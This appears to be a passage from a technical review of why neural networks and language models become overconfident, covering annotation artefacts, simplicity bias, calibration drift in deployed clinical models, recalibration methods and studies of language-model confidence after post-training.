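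The SNLI results show that models relied on the cue, but they do not establish this preference. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may exist because some hard examples are difficult or disputed for other reasons. The 72.7% score also suggests that the model made considerable use of the premise, so it had not become invariant to the more complex evidence.

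Artefacts and simplicity bias can also reinforce each other. Suppose a simple and a complex feature agree on 90% of images and conflict on the other 10%, where annotators split evenly. If the dataset keeps only images on which three annotators agree, it retains all of the first group but only a quarter of the second. Conflicting images then make up 2.7% of the data instead of 10%, and the accuracy of a rule that uses only the simple feature rises from 95% to 98.6%. The network gains less from learning the complex feature, so a preference for simple features is more likely to prevail. A network that uses only the simple feature and is calibrated on the selected data will have a confidence of 0.986. It will give the same confidence to conflicting images, for which the annotators' answers warrant 0.5.

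Three controls can show how much of the overconfidence comes from the data. One is to have several annotators relabel the images, then train matched networks on the majority votes and on the individual answers. If both networks are equally overconfident on images the annotators disagreed on, majority voting isn't the cause.

Another experiment would restore the ambiguous cases. Researchers would train one network on images selected by consensus and another on an equal number of unselected images with the same class proportions, then test both on the same unselected images. Aitchison's galaxy data would suit this experiment because the volunteers' votes indicate how much confidence each image warrants.

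The third control is to balance the cue so that it occurs equally often with each label. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting examples carelessly can create a new cue. Suppose "no" appears in 800 contradictions, 100 neutral hypotheses and 100 implied ones. Keeping 100 of the contradictions would make "no" uninformative, but removing all 800 would make it a sure sign that the label is not contradiction. *HypoNLI* (2020) explores this kind of down-sampling and adversarial training that discourages a model from using the hypothesis alone. Down-sampling also shrinks the training set, so the comparison network must be trained on a random sample of the same size.

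Training data can be balanced so that a cue no longer predicts the label. If this lowers the network's confidence on examples where the cue points to the wrong label, the cue contributed to the overconfidence. That doesn't show that simplicity bias was responsible, because balancing removes the reason for any learner to use the cue. Testing for the bias requires two datasets in which a simple and a complex feature predict the label equally well. The second dataset presents the same information as the first, but swaps which information is in simple form and which is in complex form. If the network's confidence follows whichever information is in simple form, the preference comes from the network and its training, not from a difference in how well the features predict the label.

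## Calibration drift in deployed models

A network that was trained on accurate labels and does not rely too heavily on any one feature can still lose its calibration after deployment, because the population changes while the model stays fixed. In monitoring data, this drift looks much like the effect of a shortcut feature that no longer predicts the label.

### Three kinds of change

- *Label shift* changes how common each label is, while the inputs within each class look as before. For example, a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same.
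- *Covariate shift* changes the mix of inputs, while any given input has the same chance of each label as before. For example, a hospital starts to admit older patients.
- *Concept shift* changes the relation between inputs and labels. For example, better surgery lowers the risk of death for patients with identical records.

Label shift and concept shift can spoil the calibration of even a perfect model, because they change the right probability for a given input. Covariate shift doesn't affect calibration if the model's probability is right for every input, but many models are right only on average. Suppose a model gives 80% to two kinds of patients whose true risks are 90% and 70%. It is calibrated while both kinds are equally common. If the lower-risk kind grows to 90% of the group, the average risk falls to 72%, but the model still predicts 80%. A model that ignores a predictive feature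 has the same problem, so simplicity bias makes a model more vulnerable to covariate shift.

### When positive cases become rarer

A calibrated model can become overconfident when positive cases become rarer, whichever features it uses. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and the model gives an input a 90% probability of being positive. Those are odds of 9 to 1, so the input must be nine times as common among positive cases as among negative ones. If positives then fall to 10% of all cases, and the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the prior odds become 1 to 9. Multiplying them by nine gives even odds, so the correct probability is now 50%, but the model still gives 90%.

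The correction subtracts log 9, or about 2.2, from the logit gap for every input:

| Model's probability of a positive | Right probability after the change |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.2% |

Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it leaves a 50% prediction at 50%. Label shift can also make the model underconfident. In the last row, the model is 90% confident that the cases are negative, but 98.8% of them are.

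Differences of this size occur in practice. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for predicting medium-to-giant coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease* compares two cohorts in which 2.4% and 9.7% of patients had the outcome. Adding a single number to the model's score corrected the resulting miscalibration. If incidence were the only difference between the cohorts, that number would be about 1.5 in magnitude.

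### Kidney injury models over nine years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury. The models included logistic regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network. The researchers trained them all on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

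The models continued to rank patients about equally well, but all overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. If nothing else had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of about 16.5%.

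Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the changing injury rate and the growing overprediction. But label shift alone would require the same correction for every calibrated model, so it can't explain why the models diverged. The divergence coincided with changes in how the predictors related to the injury.

Overpredicting a rare event is also different from overconfidence as defined here. If the average predicted risk stayed at 7.7% while 6.2% of patients had the injury, the model's average confidence in "no injury" would be 92.3%, and that answer would be right 93.8% of the time. The model would therefore be slightly underconfident for most patients.

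The regressions' inability to represent complex features may not explain why they drifted more. In a related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting 30-day mortality, although the penalty doesn't let a regression represent anything more complex. The ranking of methods can also reverse. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed close to calibrated over time, while random forests and boosted trees gave probabilities that were too extreme.

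EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, was in use for longer and drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Pure label shift would have lowered the average prediction, since fewer patients would have resembled those who die. Patients had become older and surgical care had improved, so the inputs and their relation to death had probably both changed.

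A model can also cause its own drift. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the predicted events, its original predictions become too high. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients without treatment.

### Corrupted images and changing advertisements

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, simulated shift in their test data. They tested image networks on 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also trained a network on 37 million examples to predict clicks on online advertisements, then replaced some of the category codes in the test data with random ones, which roughly imitates how codes appear and disappear over time.

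The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted versions of each dataset. The researchers fitted the temperature on uncorrupted held-out data.

| Test data | Standard network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
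| Advertisements, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on images but left large errors under severe corruption. It made calibration worse on advertisements, possibly because the network was underconfident on the unchanged data and the fitted temperature therefore sharpened its predictions.

The ensembles' lower ECE on images suggests that their members often disagreed, whereas the members of Shah and colleagues' ensembles all relied on the same simple feature. A shared shortcut therefore probably doesn't explain most of the overconfidence on corrupted images. These networks are also older, and *Beyond Overconfidence* found that the calibration of some newer ones improves under moderate shift.

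### Monitoring and recalibration in practice

Hospitals usually check calibration by fitting the two numbers of Platt scaling, an intercept a and a slope b, to recent outcomes:

logit of the right probability = a + b × logit of the stated probability

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A calibrated model has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. Label shift in a calibrated model changes only a, while making its probabilities uniformly too extreme changes only b. A slope far from 1 therefore suggests that label shift isn't the whole explanation.

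Recent clinical studies report calibration slopes on both sides of 1. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest that predicts whether thyroid cancer will resist radioiodine treatment. At a new hospital, the model still ranked patients well, with an AUC near 0.90, but its slope was 0.304, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3.3, and only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. The intensive-care mortality models in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* had slopes between 2.78 and 3.53, so their probabilities weren't extreme enough. That study recommends fitting Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions, then checking calibration every quarter.

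Problems with input data may be a more important trigger of calibration drift than changes in the population. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration deteriorated before ranking did. The deterioration was more strongly associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in available features than with demographics or outcome frequency. These are only associations, but a model that depends heavily on one input should be especially sensitive to its absence.

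Regular updating can keep models calibrated on average. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* monitored its models during the COVID-19 pandemic on the latest 2,000 patients, moving this window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated them whenever miscalibration passed a threshold. The models stayed calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic.

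Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how updating deployed models affects subgroups. They trained random forests on surgeries from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia, then followed the models through 2023, using 1.74 million surgeries in total. When a detector flagged worsening calibration, a testing procedure selected the mildest adequate correction, ranging from no change to a flexible recalibration. Over ten years, the mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The updates affected overall performance more than the performance gaps between men and women or between Black and White patients, and they sometimes widened those gaps. Recalibrating to the population average can therefore leave errors in a subgroup, such as the inputs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

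### Telling drift from a failing shortcut

Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays. It ranked a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one 78% of the time. This fell to 67% when researchers matched patients for age, pain and similar traits, and to 52% when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray order. If a hospital replaced its scanners, the network's predicted probabilities would likely become miscalibrated, and a monitoring system would record calibration drift.

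Suppose a simpler network looks only at the scanner and gives every X-ray from the emergency department's machine a 90% probability of fracture. At first, 90% of these images show a clear break and the rest show an intact bone, so the network is calibrated. Then the hospital starts sending routine patients to the same machine, and only half of the images show a break. The network still predicts 90%, so its average error is now 40 points, the same as in the label shift example.

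The table compares the two cases. For label shift, it assumes that 90% was originally the right probability for every input that received it, including those with conflicting cues. In the scanner example, these conflict inputs are the images of intact bones.

| Error in the stated 90% (percentage points) | Label shift | Failing shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Average, first day | 0 | 0 |
| Average, later | 40 | 40 |
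| Conflict inputs, first day | 0 | 90 |
| Conflict inputs, later | 40 | 90 |
| Conflict inputs, after recalibration on recent data | 0 | 50 |

The hospital's change is a covariate shift because the chance of a fracture given both the scanner and the visible bone stays the same. A network that used both would have remained calibrated. The deployed network relied on the scanner from the start, and this hurt its calibration once the mix of patients changed.

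Recalibration removes the average error in both cases, so researchers can use it to distinguish them only if they also examine the conflict inputs. They can also test for label shift by reweighting the old data. When positives fall from 50% to 10%, each old positive case gets a weight of 0.2 and each old negative case a weight of 1.8. If label shift is the whole explanation, the model's error on the reweighted old data will match its error on the new data. In the scanner example, the hospital's overall fracture rate may stay the same, in which case reweighting by class would predict no error.

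Researchers should identify conflict inputs by what the inputs contain, not by whether the cue disagreed with the final diagnosis. Any model that uses a cue, even one that weighs it correctly, will look overconfident on cases selected because the cue turned out to be wrong.

### Searching for confident errors after temperature scaling

Conflict inputs are hard to check on the first day because they may be rare and nobody may know which cue misleads. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, developed a search for such cases. They applied temperature scaling first so that oversized logits alone wouldn't explain the errors they found.

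Their search looks for predictions that an unusually small change to the pixels can reverse, compared with other predictions of similar confidence. A person then labels these images. The researchers divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence:

ratio = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

For 20 images with an average confidence of 0.9, the expected number of errors is 2, so finding 8 gives a ratio of 4.

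In one experiment, a network was trained to distinguish cats from dogs on images from which black cats had been removed. The network showed little overconfidence on the test images as a whole, and random sampling found errors at about the expected rate. But among the first 20 images that the search selected, errors were four times as common as expected. Most of the errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds that the network had classified as cats.

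Label shift can't explain these errors. Removing black cats made cats rarer in training than in testing, which should have made the network answer "cat" too rarely. The errors were also concentrated in images where colour misled the network. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on colour photographs of faces and tested it on greyscale ones. Even among randomly sampled images, errors were nearly twice as common as expected, which is unsurprising when a change affects most inputs.

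The cat experiment shows that the network relied on colour, but not that it ignored everything else. For one misclassified dog, an explanation tool suggested that the network had responded to a light-coloured hand. After a small change to the pixels, the network classified the picture correctly and seemed to respond to the dog's dark nose. It had apparently learned to use the nose, the more useful feature, but had given it too little weight.

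## Evidence from language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a softmax probability for each token, but an answer that can be worded in many ways has no single probability like an image classifier's. Researchers therefore measure a language model's confidence in several ways, and a finding about one measure need not hold for the others:

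- *Token probability* is the softmax probability of the next token. It works well for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers that have the same meaning.
- *Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "90% sure".

Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time. Their shared meaning has a probability of 0.95, even though no single wording is above 0.5. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of the most common meaning by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group.

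Measures of confidence can disagree about the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. None of the answers expressed doubt, but their inconsistency showed that the model was guessing.

Token probability is also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written "the answer should be C", it gives C a probability close to 1 as the next letter, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probability with stated confidence in three models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually slightly less well calibrated.

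### Eleven models on six question sets

In their main study, Michael and colleagues asked eleven models to answer questions and to give the probability that each answer was right. Average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The table shows the results for each question set, averaged over the eleven models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference (points) |
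|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval (predicting lifespans) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |

For HaluEval, the researchers fixed the "accuracy" figure themselves, since it is the share of supplied answers that were true. If each set counts equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%. The headline figures therefore seem to depend on how the sets are weighted, but the models are overconfident on average either way.

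The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles and had an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved only 37% on average but had an average confidence of 78%. On the same questions, then, the strong solvers were slightly underconfident, while the weak ones were overconfident by 41 points. These figures cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply.

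### Hard questions and easy questions

Overconfidence was generally greatest where accuracy was low. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, and it can arise from the choice of questions alone. Suppose a model states 75% confidence on every question in a large collection and gets 95% of the easy half and 55% of the hard half right, so it is calibrated on the whole collection. The same model would show 20 points of overconfidence on a test drawn from the hard half and 20 points of underconfidence on one drawn from the easy half.

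LifeEval varies difficulty in a way that is visible in the prompt. Each prompt contains a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from US life tables. For a margin of 1 year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

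The choice of questions can't fully explain this result, because each question states the margin and a calibrated model would adjust to it, but these models adjusted too little. A model that always reported the midpoint between the true probability and a default of 60% would give 35% and 76%, close to the observed averages. Michael and colleagues similarly explain the effect by treating confidence as a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

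They also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. On their scale, 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty, and a value near 1 means it hardly responds. The average was 0.17 for five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence stayed near 80% whatever the margin.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong evidence of memorisation in 71% of the answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still scored 0.18. Memorisation therefore doesn't account for all of the reasoning models' advantage. Simplicity bias doesn't readily explain the hard-easy effect, because the information the weaker models neglected was a single number in the question.

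### Planted associations

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether statistical associations in training text cause confident errors. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with attributes such as birthplace and employer, and linked surnames to these attributes. Each attribute matched the person's surname with probability ρ and was random otherwise. They trained small language models on 10,000 of the profiles, then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of new fictional people created by changing middle names.

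A good detector should distinguish answers about known people from answers about invented ones. The researchers tried scores based on token probabilities and classifiers trained on the models' activations. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most did poorly at ρ = 0.9, where the models tended to give invented people the birthplace that matched their surname. Results were similar for a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained further on the profiles. Training models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ increased. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

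These experiments show that confidence can be a poor way to detect invented people, but they don't show that the confidence was too high. If ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time for new people generated by the same rule, so a confidence of 0.9 would be calibrated for them. The test counted every answer about an invented person as a hallucination, much as every answer about the handwritten zeros was wrong in Wimmer and colleagues' experiment.

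Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem with the same limitation. In their artificial data, the label is +1 with probability 0.99 in one part, −1 with probability 0.99 in another, and random elsewhere. They show that certain models that fit the training data exactly and still generalise well give unseen inputs in the two predictable parts a score close to 0.98 or −0.98. No confidence threshold below 0.98 flags these inputs as unseen. But the confidence is warranted, because the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first part and −0.98 in the second.

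The surname rule resembles a simple feature in that it has a shorter description length: a table of surnames and birthplaces is shorter than a list of 10,000 people and their birthplaces. But the experiment varied how often the surname was right, not how simple the rule was. Even a learner with no preference for simplicity should rely on the surname when it has never encountered the person. A better test would use people the learner has encountered whose birthplaces contradict their surnames, because their full names determine the right answer, but the study's accuracy figures combine these people with everyone else.

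Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and three other large models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows the associations in these models' training data, so they estimated them from how often the people and things named in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those named in the model's answer. Where this overlap was greater, the models stated higher confidence, their repeated answers agreed more often, and detectors applied to two of the models performed worse. Most of the detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

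Overlap is a weak substitute for a planted cue because well-documented facts also produce overlap, so confidence should rise with it wherever accuracy does. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as much with the wrong answer as with the right one, which suggests a shortcut. But Adve's own name also overlaps more with the wrong answer, so the evidence specific to her may not have conflicted with the general association.

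### Post-training and the reward for guessing

A rival explanation attributes overconfidence to post-training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

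A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train base models, is lowest when the model writes A 60% of the time. If a grader instead awards 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, writing A with frequency q earns an average of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points, which is highest at q = 1. The rewarded model always answers A, so its agreement is 100% and its accuracy is 60%, whichever features it uses.

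Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that under right-or-wrong scoring, "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use such scoring. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. The 4-point penalty in Kang and colleagues' experiment corresponds to t = 0.8. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 at t = 0.75, although Kalai and colleagues give the latter as 2, apparently by mistake.

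The argument explains why models answer when they are unsure, but not why they state 95% confidence. A benchmark that ignores stated confidence gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model stated 95% or 50%.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models should be calibrated. Suppose a model's agreement is 70% on a group of questions, but it gets only 60% of them right. Its cross-entropy would fall if it gave less probability to its most likely answer whenever agreement was 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They conjecture that models learn these adjustments during pretraining when they are easy to learn, which requires the model to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing.

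They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the smallest. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In the closest comparison, the researchers tested three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model:

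- The base version was fairly well calibrated.
- So was a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy loss.
- A version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

The three versions share an architecture and pretraining data, so this is good evidence that post-training can harm calibration. But the last stage changed both the loss and the training examples, and the researchers didn't test which features each version used.

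Written reasoning can have the opposite effect. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different one. Accuracy, which is scored on the most common answer, was therefore higher than the agreement among attempts.

Good calibration in base models doesn't rule out simplicity bias. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem covers only adjustments that depend on the model's confidence, not on features the model ignores. In the earlier calculation based on Hermann and colleagues' data, a network that used only the shortcut had an ECE of zero but was overconfident whenever the features conflicted. A base model could also be well calibrated overall but overconfident on such inputs.

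### Prompts that fit several rules

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers can therefore write examples that fit two rules and then test the model on a case where the rules give different answers. An earlier study, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), ran a similar test by fine-tuning RoBERTa on sentences that fit both a grammatical rule and a surface rule, such as whether "the" came before "a".

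Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In film and restaurant reviews, both versions generally used sentiment rather than length or the final punctuation mark. Punctuation is simpler by most definitions, but pretraining may have made sentiment easier for the model to use. On tasks with pairs of texts, the base version tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version used the intended meaning. Post-training can therefore change both the feature a model uses and its confidence, so comparing base and post-trained models may mix the two effects.

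A preference for the simpler rule appears more clearly with abstract data. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) gave GPT-4 bit strings whose labels fit both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits". GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. But Sun and Saparov (*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, 2025) found that models asked to explain observations in complex settings struggled to produce hypotheses that were both correct and as simple as possible.

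Preferring the simpler rule can be justified. Deora and colleagues explain the preference with Bayes' rule. A complex family contains more rules, so each one starts with a smaller share of the probability. Suppose each input has five bits, and "copy one bit" and "majority of three bits" are equally likely families. The first contains 5 rules and the second 10. If the examples rule out all but one rule from each family, the odds in favor of the simple rule are (1/5) to (1/10), or 2 to 1, so the warranted confidence in it is 0.67. With twenty bits, there are 20 simple rules and 1,140 complex ones, and the warranted confidence is 0.98. A model that gave the simple rule 0.98 in both cases would be overconfident only in the five-bit case.

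Deora and colleagues report which rule GPT-4 followed but not how confident it was. They did examine the output probabilities of small models trained on random sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. These probabilities were close to the frequencies calculated with the right number of preceding symbols. The small models preferred the simpler explanation without becoming noticeably overconfident.

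*Elicitation Matters* (2026) comes closer to measuring confidence when several rules fit. It gave models a few points from an unknown function and calculated where the functions that fit those points disagreed most. With neutral prompts, the models' uncertainty often correlated weakly or even negatively with this disagreement. Warning the models that many functions fit the data helped when they were asked about one location at a time, but much less when they were asked about all locations together. The study compares only the ranking of locations, not the level of confidence.

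Ambiguous questions in ordinary language cause similar problems, but the result depends on how confidence is measured. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often use one reading of an underspecified question and answer it consistently. Token probabilities and agreement between answers then show little uncertainty, though some models' stated confidence reflects the ambiguity better. Models also rarely indicate that a problem lacks information. In *QuestBench* (2025), "not sure" was the correct answer to 41.8% of a set of planning problems, but three models gave it in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases.

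These failures can occur without a model favoring a simple rule over a complex one. One question in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) is how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising, and neither reading is clearly simpler. The study also found that even combining many uncertainty scores doesn't separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge. *Position* (2025) argues that uncertainty about which task the user has in mind is distinct from both.

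None of these studies isolates simplicity bias as a cause of overconfidence in language models. Studies that compare a simple rule with a complex one mostly record which the model chooses, while the studies of confidence don't vary how simple the rules are. Researchers could vary simplicity and measure confidence together by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same bit-string prompts, stating which rules are possible and how likely each one is. Bayes' rule would then give the probability the model should assign for every test input. If the base model gave the simple rule too much probability, post-training couldn't be the cause. Researchers would also need to swap which rule is simple, as in the control for annotation cues, to separate simplicity from other reasons for favouring a rule.
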